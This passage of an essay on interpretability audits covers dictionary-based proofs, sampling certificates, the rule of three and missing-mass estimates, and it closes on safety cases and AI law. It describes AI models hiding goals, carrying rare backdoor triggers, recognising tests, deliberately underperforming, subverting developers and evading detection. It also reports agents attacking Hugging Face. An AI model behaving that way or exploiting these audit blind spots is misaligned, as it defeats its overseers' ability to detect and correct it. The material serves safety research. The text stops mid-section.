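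The difficulty grows with the number of errors. Suppose that 100 unexplained parts each shift a score by 0.1. If their signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but if they all push in the same direction, the total is 10. A model whose correct answer leads by 5 would nearly always be right, but a proof that can't rule out the worst combination has to count the answer as wrong. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to the method. Tighter limits on each error help, but ruling out the worst combination requires showing something about how the errors combine, which means explaining part of what was left unexplained.

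### Proofs from dictionaries

Later work shows that explaining more of a network can sometimes remove the need for a worst-case assumption. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines small networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had described most of such a network but treated its MLP as a black box. The paper explains the MLP's part of the calculation as a form of numerical integration and supports this with a formal proof.

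*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several layers at once. Suppose that the reconstruction at one layer is within $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ of the true activation. The next layer can stretch this error by at most its own Lipschitz constant $K_l$. The crosscoder's account of how the layer transforms its latents adds a further error, at most $t_l$, so

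$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l .$$

If the initial error and every $t_l$ are 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 1.1 when each $K_l$ is 1, and about 205 when each $K_l$ is 2. So a proof of this kind has to bound the amplification between layers as well as show that the residual at each layer is small.

Bounding $t_l$ is hard because latents interact. Checking every combination of active latents would take far too long, so the proposed proof considers latents one at a time and then adds a bound on their interactions. Suppose one latent contributes 1 to the input of an MLP neuron and another contributes −1. The ReLU outputs for the two latents taken separately are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but the neuron outputs 0 when both are active because their contributions cancel. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* derives a measure of this error for each pair of latents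 at each neuron. Two latents can therefore reconstruct an activation exactly and still make the proof's bound looser, if the next layer's neurons respond to both.

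## What can be certified from a finite sample of inputs?

An auditor can use a finite sample of inputs to certify an upper limit on a model's average loss, or on how often something happens, but not to certify that something never happens. Sampling takes much less work than a worst-case proof because the auditor doesn't have to explain the network first. The guarantee has a stated probability of error, usually 5%, and covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

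### A certificate that uses the dictionary

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) certify a language model's average loss from measurements of its spliced model. They measure loss in bits, so a model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite, so they first average the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, every loss then lies between about 1 and 18 bits. The width of this range, $\Delta$, is 16.97 bits, which is also the loss of a uniform guess. They call a certificate vacuous if it isn't below that loss.

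They run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of web text and collect every latent that becomes active at least once into a pool. Then they draw $N$ fresh sequences of 32 tokens and measure three quantities. $\hat{L}$ is the average loss of the spliced model when it can use only latents from the pool. The reconstruction loss gap, $\hat{g}$, is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a sequence and the unrestricted spliced model's. Finally, $\hat{u}$ is the share of sequences on which the SAE needs a latent from outside the pool. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original model's true average loss $L$ satisfies

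$$L \;\le\; \hat{L} + \hat{g} + \Delta\,\hat{u} + 2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The first three terms follow from two comparisons. The original model's average loss exceeds the unrestricted spliced model's by at most the gap. The restricted and unrestricted spliced models agree unless a sequence needs a latent from outside the pool, in which case their losses differ by at most $\Delta$. The square roots allow for an unrepresentative sample and come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $N$ independent bounded values is likely to be from its true mean.

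At layer 30, near the end of the model, with 10,000 sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, the terms add up to

$$6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 = 7.92 \text{ bits}.$$

This is far below the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess, but a uniform guess is a low standard because it gives common and rare words the same probability. The original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to that loss certifies a bound of 5.50 bits without any dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this direct bound is tighter. They intend their certificate to test whether the dictionary preserves enough of the model's predictions to support a bound at all.

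The certificate also double-counts the damage from splicing. The splice raises the loss by about 0.92 bits, which $\hat{L}$ already includes, and the gap adds about the same amount again. The average absolute difference nearly equals the average increase, so the splice must have made almost every sequence harder to predict.

### Most layers do worse

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated the measurement at eight layers. The fourth column below gives the value that the certificate approaches as the sample grows, and the last gives how often the original and spliced models rank the same next token first:

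| Layer | Loss of spliced model (bits) | Loss gap (bits) | Certificate with unlimited samples (bits) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
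| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layers 4 to 16, the certificate stays vacuous no matter how many sequences are tested. Layer 16's certificate is only narrowly vacuous, and 0.88 of its 17.05 bits come from sequences that need a latent outside the pool. A larger pool might therefore make it non-vacuous, but wouldn't do so for the earlier layers. Even at layer 30, the spliced model's top-ranked token differs from the original model's a third of the time, so behaviour can change considerably even when the certificate is non-vacuous.

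To find out why the early layers do badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the activation and its reconstruction through the following layers one at a time and compared the results. The error was already considerable at layers 4 and 8 and grew sharply within a layer or two, while at layers 24 to 30 it started small and hardly grew. Later layers therefore have better reconstructions and less of the amplification that a Lipschitz constant would bound. Depth made much less difference in GPT-2 small, so the pattern may be specific to this model and its dictionaries.

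Part of the problem may be the number of active latents. The Llama dictionaries were built to use 192 per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the largest 64 so that the three models they studied would have equally sparse descriptions. At layer 30, a stricter version of the certificate needed about 774,000 sequences to become non-vacuous with 16 active latents, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. Better reconstruction explains only part of this improvement, because the stricter version also adds a penalty that depends on the size of the pool, which can grow when more latents are active. Still, an early layer could do much better with all 192 latents, so its failure at 64 is weak evidence against the dictionary itself.

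### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate bounds an average loss on web text, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal claim only that. They also tested whether it matters which latents are active by randomly reassigning every latent's strength to another latent's direction. The loss gap grew substantially in all three models. As they point out, a dictionary that nobody can interpret could be just as sensitive to this change, so the result doesn't show that the latents' labels are correct.

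If a hidden component is inactive on every sampled sequence, a model that has it can get the same certificate as a model without it.

### Why averages hide rare components

A component of size $a$ that has no latent adds $a^2$ to the squared residual whenever it is active, provided it is perpendicular to the rest of the residual. If it is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, it adds only $p\,a^2$ to the mean squared residual.

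Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1 and the dictionary leaves 10% of it unexplained. A missing component of size 1, as large as a typical activation, that appears on one token in a million raises the unexplained share from 10% to 10.0001%. The component would need a size of about 32 to raise the share to 10.1%.

A component that is active on a fraction $p$ of sequences can change the average loss by at most $p\Delta$, even if it ruins the predictions on those sequences. If it is active on one sequence in a million, the change is at most 0.000017 bits. The certificate's allowance for sampling error is 0.75 bits, about 44,000 times as much.

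An auditor who relies on the average squared residual gains precision very slowly as the sample grows. Suppose the squared residual varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average over $n$ tokens then has a typical error of $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to one millionth only when $n$ reaches ten billion. Yet three million tokens would have a 95% chance of including the component at least once, so looking for individual occurrences takes far fewer tokens than averaging, provided the auditor can recognise the component when it appears.

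### The rule of three

If an event has probability $p$ on each independent input, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ inputs without a sighting, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n} .$$

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is standard in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators expect it when a suspected side effect never occurs in a trial. At confidence level $1-\delta$, the 3 becomes $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the bound at 99% confidence is $4.6/n$.

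For a model that receives 100 million requests a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Inputs tested without a sighting | Upper limit on frequency | Occurrences still possible per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.3, or about two a week |

The rule of three suits rare events much better than Hoeffding's inequality. If an event never occurs in 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.2% on its rate, about 40 times higher than the rule of three gives, because its limit shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$.

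The inputs must be independent, so an auditor should usually count texts rather than tokens. A million tokens from 1,000 long documents may provide only 1,000 chances to find a trigger that depends on the document's subject. Short sequences, however many the auditor tests, can't reveal a component that becomes active only late in a long conversation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, who used 32-token sequences, would miss any such component.

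No feasible sample comes close to covering every input. *Missing data as data* observes that a count of zero is stronger evidence of absence when nearly the whole population has been checked. A survey of burglaries can check nearly the whole population, but there are about $10^{255}$ different 50-token prompts in Llama's vocabulary.

### Zero sightings with an unreliable detector

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect before interpreting a count of zero. The same question is crucial for a dictionary. Suppose the auditor notices a fraction $s$ of the component's occurrences. The chance of a sighting on each input is then $sp$, and the limit becomes

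$$p \le \frac{3}{s\,n} .$$

If the relevant latent fires on half of the component's occurrences, a million inputs without a detection give a limit of 6 in a million instead of 3. If it fires on one occurrence in 100, the limit is 300 in a million. If the dictionary has no latent for the component, or the latent's label doesn't convey its meaning, $s$ is zero and no sample, however large, gives a limit.

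An auditor who uses the rule therefore needs a lower bound on $s$, which a clean sample can't provide. Planted behaviours could provide one, but as with recall estimates, natural components may not resemble planted ones. Assuming that $s$ is close to 1 means assuming concept coverage, which the audit was supposed to establish.

### Estimating what the sample missed

The sample does contain a clue to how much it missed. If many things appeared exactly once, there are probably others that could easily have appeared but didn't. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this idea while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate of the total probability of everything unseen, called the missing mass, is

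$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n},$$

where $K_1$ is the number of distinct items that appeared exactly once. The estimate works because an item with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass and $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected value of $K_1/n$. The two are almost equal when $p$ is small, and both are negligible when $p$ is large enough for the item to appear many times.

Suppose an auditor sorts a million conversations by topic and finds 500 topics with exactly one conversation each. The missing mass is then about 500 in a million, so roughly one new conversation in 2,000 will be on a topic absent from the sample. Ten million conversations a day would include about 5,000 on such topics.

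The original Good-Turing estimate assumes that each observation is a single item, but a token activates several latents at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends the estimate to observations with several features and gives a confidence interval valid for any sample size. If $K_1$ latents were each active on exactly one of $n$ sampled tokens, $K_1/n$ estimates the expected number of previously unseen latents that the next token will activate.

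Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's figures allow a rough check of this estimate. About 0.2% of the 131,072 latents at layer 30, or about 260, were active on exactly one of the 2.24 million calibration tokens. This gives a Good–Turing estimate of about 0.00012 unseen latents per token, or 0.0037 per 32-token sequence. On fresh text, 29 of 10,000 sequences, a fraction of 0.0029, contained at least one unseen latent. The agreement is good, given the small count and the fact that one sequence can contain several unseen latents.

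The missing mass is useful to an auditor because it indicates how often latents that have never been active will become active. Nobody can label such a latent, because there are no texts to label it from. With only 280,000 calibration tokens, about 25% of new sequences needed a latent outside the pool, which an auditor working from that sample could not have labelled.

### A single trigger among common items

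Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all unseen items, and ordinary items often make up most of that total. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that most existing results concern only this total, although researchers may need the probability of each unseen item. In the conversation example, the estimate alone leaves open whether a dangerous topic accounts for all of the 0.05% or almost none of it. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.0003% for any one unseen topic specified in advance.

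The estimate can also be badly wrong in relative terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the true probabilities are. For a million conversations, this limits the typical error to about 0.08%, which is more than the estimate of 0.05%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, without assumptions about the probabilities, the ratio of the estimate to the truth may not approach 1 as the sample grows.

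A hidden trigger shows how those assumptions fail. Suppose a model receives 1,000 common kinds of request, plus one trigger with a probability of one in 100 million. After a million requests, every common kind has appeared many times and the trigger has probably not appeared. In that case, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. The estimate is based on the rare kinds that did appear, and a deliberately chosen trigger needn't belong to a larger group of rare kinds.

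An estimate of missing mass over latents also doesn't account for components that have no latent. Every latent could fire thousands of times in the auditor's sample, making the estimate zero, and the dictionary could still lack a latent for a safety-relevant component.

### Which claims an experiment can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of what finite experiments can establish about how a network works. It defines a claim's falsifiers as all the possible mechanisms for which the claim is false. It then examines how easily an experiment can distinguish the real mechanism from the falsifier that looks most like it.

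They measure this with the KL divergence, the average amount of evidence that one trial provides for the true mechanism over an alternative. When there is only one kind of trial, the information distance is

$$D = \inf_{\theta'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta'}\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ describes the results under the real mechanism and $\theta'$ ranges over the falsifiers. If the experimenter can choose among several kinds of trial, the distance uses the best mixture of them. A certificate must have a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim. He, Wu and colleagues prove that a certificate which is sure to assert the claim when it is true needs, on average, at least

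$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. They also give a method that approaches this cost as $\alpha$ becomes very small. If $D = 0$, a valid certificate asserts the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however large the sample.

The paper applies the theory to circuits and to a measure of integrated information. The following application to rare hidden components isn't one of its results, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

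Let each trial be a random input on which a perfect detector reports whether the component is active. Suppose the component is never active, and the auditor wants to certify that its frequency is below $c$. The falsifiers are all frequencies of $c$ or more. The one that looks most like the truth is $c$ itself, under which an input shows no activity with probability $1-c$ rather than 1. So

$$D = \ln\frac{1}{1-c} \approx c, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{c} \approx \frac{3}{c}$$

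for $\alpha = 5\%$. Solving for $c$ gives $3/n$, the rule of three. The theorem assumes that every outcome has some positive probability, so strictly one has to take a small frequency $p$ and let it approach zero, which gives the same distance.

Unlike the rule alone, the derivation also gives the required sample when the detector sometimes fires. If the true frequency is 2 in a million and the auditor wants to certify that it is below 3 in a million, the statistical distance between the two is only about 0.19 in a million. The required sample then rises to at least 16 million inputs, from one million when the detector never fires. The same would happen if the component were never active but the detector raised two false alarms per million inputs. He, Wu and colleagues find more generally that, near the boundary of a claim, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap between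 the true value and the boundary.

### Why "never" has distance zero

Now let the claim be that the component is never active. Every positive frequency is a falsifier, including one in a billion and one in a trillion. The distance is

$$D = \inf_{c > 0} \ln\frac{1}{1-c} = 0 ,$$

so no sample size is enough.

This can be shown without the theorem. Suppose a procedure examines $n$ inputs and declares "never" with probability $q$ when it finds no activity. If the component has frequency $c > 0$, the procedure finds no activity with probability $(1-c)^n$, which approaches 1 as $c$ approaches 0. For small $c$, it therefore makes a false declaration with probability close to $q$. To keep that error to 5% for every such $c$, $q$ must be at most 5%. Even when the component is never active, the procedure then declares "never" no more often than an auditor who ignores the data and declares it at random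 one time in 20.

The opposite claim is easy to establish. If the detector has no false alarms, a single sighting proves that the component is sometimes active.

### Distance zero through lack of access

A claim can also have distance zero because the experiment doesn't record the right thing. He, Wu and colleagues constructed two small systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs two steps after an input have exactly the same probabilities, so no number of these input–output tests can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four trials.

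Partial internal access can fail too. When one unit was left unrecorded, networks with very different internal organisation produced identical one-step recordings. In a related case with two hidden units, setting the value of one of them once was enough to distinguish networks that passive recordings could not.

An audit that records only a dictionary's labels has partial access of this kind. If two models differ only in a component that never changes the list of labels, the distance between them under this access is zero. Recording the whole activation, or editing it and observing the output, might make the distance positive.

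### Claims about every component

Claims about every component, such as "nothing dangerous is hidden", take more work to certify than claims that some component exists. He, Wu and colleagues tested claims of the second kind in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim said that a few attention heads are sufficient for a task, so certifying it required only one successful set of heads. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim.

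Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set, so the total number of interventions is the sum of those needed for each. Ruling out single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model. Ruling out pairs took 100,000 to 300,000, because the models had 56,280 to 165,600 pairs. Each pair needed only about two interventions because a set counted as sufficient only if it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such a set would fail twice in a row less than 1% of the time, so two failures were enough to rule out a pair.

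A safety claim would usually need a much stricter threshold. Suppose an auditor wants to certify, for each of 131,072 latents, that removing it changes the model's refusals on fewer than 1% of prompts. Each latent needs about 300 prompts without a change, so testing them all takes about 39 million runs. Two latents that look harmless individually can together carry a backdoor, so the auditor might also want to test pairs, which would take about 2.6 trillion runs. Measuring latent activations takes fewer runs than removing latents, because a single run shows how strongly every latent is active.

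He, Wu and colleagues could make claims about every attention head because a model's architecture determines the complete list of heads. A dictionary's latents may not cover all of the model's concepts, so ruling out every latent certifies a claim only about the dictionary, unless the auditor also has evidence that the dictionary covers those concepts.

### When the inputs change

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. If a component is 1,000 times as common in deployment as in the test data, a million clean inputs bound its frequency in deployment at 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. If the test data has no examples of a kind of request that makes up 1% of deployment, the component could be active on all of those requests, so the bound can't fall below 1% however many inputs the auditor adds from the same test distribution.

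Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested their certificate on altered text while keeping the original pool of latents. It stayed non-vacuous when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random and became vacuous on sequences made entirely of random tokens. The second result was probably unavoidable, because no model can predict uniformly random tokens better than a uniform guess. In both cases, they recalculated the certificate using the altered text. An auditor with only the original text would still have the original certificate and no warning that it no longer applies.

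A person who knows a trigger can type it deliberately, so their chance of activating it is close to 100% however rare it is in ordinary text. A limit of 3 in a million therefore applies only to accidental activation. The guarantees also fail if a model was trained to avoid detection, because what auditors observe during testing may not represent what the model does in use.

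## What completeness claims do safety audits make and need?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used dictionaries to investigate misbehaviour they had already seen or suspected, which doesn't require a complete dictionary. An audit needs a complete dictionary when auditors treat the absence of a suspicious latent as evidence that a model is safe. Some safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) would depend on that inference. Others rely instead on the claim that safeguards would contain even a model with a hidden goal.

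### Explaining misbehaviour that is already known

OpenAI researchers had a model that they had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had begun to misbehave on other topics too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how they looked for the latents responsible. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair consisting of a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. They then estimated how much each latent's direction $d_i$ had contributed to an answer:

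$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a$ is the activation on a token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the answer's loss. The result approximates how much the loss would rise if the activation were average along $d_i$. If the activation is 3 units above average in that direction and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, the latent contributes 0.6 to that answer. If it contributes only 0.1 to the acceptable answer, the difference of 0.5 makes the latent suspect.

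The dictionaries OpenAI uses for this typically have 2 million latents. The formula can rank all of them with little compute, but testing each one by editing the model would take too much, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100. They strengthened or suppressed each latent, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the 100 could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. The same method worked on a second model, which sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs.

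The calculation uses the whole activation without the SAE's encoder, so it includes any part of the residual that lies along a latent's direction. But it can't rank a direction that isn't in the dictionary.

One latent came first in both rankings and had the strongest effect in both cases, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary, and the answers produced by strengthening it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. An auditor who read only the first description might well have dismissed the latent as harmless. Dupre la Tour and Mossing noticed it because they already had examples of the misbehaviour.

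Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's testing, reports a similar investigation. Researchers looked for latents whose activity on prompts meant to elicit misbehaviour had increased during training. Several represented fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model recognised some of the tests. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is good evidence that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour.

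A concept like this may not have a single latent. OpenAI's *Research and releases* summarises a study of "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how its work will be monitored or rewarded. The study found that this reasoning appears to draw on several overlapping processes.

Weng and colleagues at Alibaba tried to catalogue safety-related latents in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before there was a particular incident to explain, and labelled 1,758 of them. For the dictionary with the most safety latents, predictions based on the labels had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the latents' actual activity. The catalogue may help people investigate pornography or violence, but nobody knows how many latents a complete catalogue would need.

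### What a safety case has to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The word "acceptably" allows some remaining risk, so a safety case doesn't always have to prove that nothing is hidden.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several arguments a developer could make: that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause harm. A complete dictionary would help most with the last, because that argument depends most directly on the model's goals.

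The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can also depend on whether it is hiding some of them. In 2024, Anthropic described a hypothetical case in which a developer can't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming on capability tests. A low score then supports the safety case only if the developer has other evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform.

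OpenAI's recent proposals rely mainly on safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

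According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run.

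OpenAI also wants live monitors with high recall, which would catch nearly all misaligned actions. A monitor can do this without explaining the whole model. But developers can measure its recall only on misbehaviour they have planted or found by other means, so they must make the same assumption about unknown cases as an auditor who uses a dictionary.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and relies heavily on sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A safety argument based on such safeguards can succeed even if the model has a hidden goal, provided the safeguards work. OpenAI added that its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July showed the danger of relying on sandboxing alone.

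Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, so the most capable models, which most need this standard, would have the most difficulty meeting it.

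Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects unprincipled judgements and strong commercial pressure, so that companies would continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. A dictionary could make this worse if reviewers mistook a long list of harmless labels for proof that the model contained nothing else.

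### Claims that outside assessors can test

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to test four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In summary, they are:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
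- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

None of these claims is quite the same as saying that a model has no hidden goal. The third concerns a finite set of past events, so assessors could in principle check all the records instead of a sample. But even if they found no problems, the model could still have a goal that hasn't become active yet.

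The fourth claim comes closest to concept coverage, since it requires a detector to fire whenever the model reasons in a certain way. Apollo can test this only on known examples of subversive reasoning. It plans to publish its conclusions together with the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers see what those conclusions cover.

Another assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This work, like OpenAI's earlier debugging, does not require a complete dictionary. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

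### What laws presume

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI laws increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests can't supply. A model that hides an objective during testing can give the same answers as a model without that objective.

They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. For each one, they compared the access its evidence seems to require with the access outside testers normally have, and they call the difference the audit gap. Their scale of access starts with observing behaviour, then moves through reading documentation and partial access to internals to full access to the model, and finally to oversight built into the state. They gave SB 53 their worst rating because they think checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require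 access that independent testers don't currently have.

The gap doesn't mean that SB 53 requires a developer to prove that a model has no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer may satisfy the letter of a law with documentation or its own attestation. They note that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required third parties to make safety determinations, a requirement SB 53 dropped. The ratings also involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu had checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text.

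Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to demanding interpretation, since it requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard for how faithful that interpretation must be. A list of active latents might seem to meet the requirement even if it left out what mattered.

Some of the risks developers have to assess could still depend on hidden components. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which implements SB 53 and the AI Act, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. A concealed goal could create this risk, although the company can address it with containment as well as interpretation.

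### A proposal for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to examine models' internals, but they don't propose reading a complete dictionary. In their pilot, a developer would first make a testable claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons in a stated context. It would support the claim with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Minimum standard |
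|---|---|
| A probe that detects when a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUROC of at least 0.95 |
| Removal of the components thought to cause the behaviour | A change of at least 1.5 standard deviations in refusal rates |
| Comparison of the model before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the circuit became stronger |

A tester would then try to reproduce the results in a secure environment and publish the outcome either way. Seth and Sankarapu argue that agreement among the three would be more convincing than any one of them alone, since a probe can detect a concept that plays no part in the behaviour.

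The minimum score required of the probe is too low to show that an internal description is complete. In Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent, the probe on a dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.951 and would have passed, even though the dictionary had lost relevant information.

The minimum is based on a study of deception in which probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each deceptive response it caught, so flagged responses would need a second, more careful check.

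A more basic limitation is that the pilot excludes any claim without a definite test. It could include "the model refuses these requests", but it could include "the model has no hidden objective" only if someone specified the objective. The pilot would therefore improve the evidence for particular safety properties without closing the gap that motivated it. Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this problem by recommending that regulators ask for narrower claims if internal evidence proves unreliable.

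### How complete does interpretability have to be?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for examining models much more thoroughly in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as flaws nobody had thought to look for. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027. Developers could then use it as an independent check on training, as a doctor uses a scan to check whether a treatment has worked.

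Amodei's argument depends on interpretability finding problems that a model's behaviour conceals. But finding "most problems" is a weaker standard than completeness, and he acknowledged that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts that models probably contain.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in another 2025 essay that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. His reasons included the errors that dictionaries leave and the difficulty of proving that something is absent. He still considered interpretability worth pursuing as one of several layers of protection, because it might catch some problems that other methods miss.

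A simple calculation shows what each of them could gain from an imperfect tool. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If a tool detects such goals with probability $r$ and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after it finds nothing is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-r)}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-r)} .$$

If a tool that detects 80% of hidden goals finds none, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 2.2%. With a tool that detects 99%, it falls to about 0.1%. A tool can therefore be valuable without being complete, but the auditor needs to know its detection rate, $r$, and the dictionary's own quality measures don't provide it.

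Adding a second tool that also detects 80% of hidden goals lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 2.2% to about 0.4%, provided the two tools' misses are independent. If the second tool misses the same goals as the first, it adds nothing. Shared misses are the main weakness in the argument for several imperfect layers. A goal that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears could escape a behavioural test, a probe and a dictionary, all because nobody has tested the trigger. Containment is then a more useful additional layer because it can work without detecting the goal in advance.

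DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved further from the aim of near-complete understanding. After disappointing results on harmful intent, it made SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues set out a "pragmatic vision" for the field, proposing to judge methods by their success on measurable tasks that resemble important safety problems. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 that year, so it hadn't abandoned dictionaries.

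Seth and Sankarapu see a similar shift at the largest developers other than Anthropic, and consider it a retreat from the evidence that governance needs. It is less of a retreat if ambitious interpretability was unlikely to supply that evidence in time. The field still had no agreed answer in 2026. Barez and colleagues include both pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six research orientations, and write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

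### How an auditor could word a limited claim

An auditor can make a useful claim without settling this dispute if they state what the evidence covers. Safety engineers already do something similar. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), they define which parts of the world belong to the system and the conditions under which it will operate. They usually consider intended use rather than deliberate attacks.

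The following wording is an illustration with invented figures:

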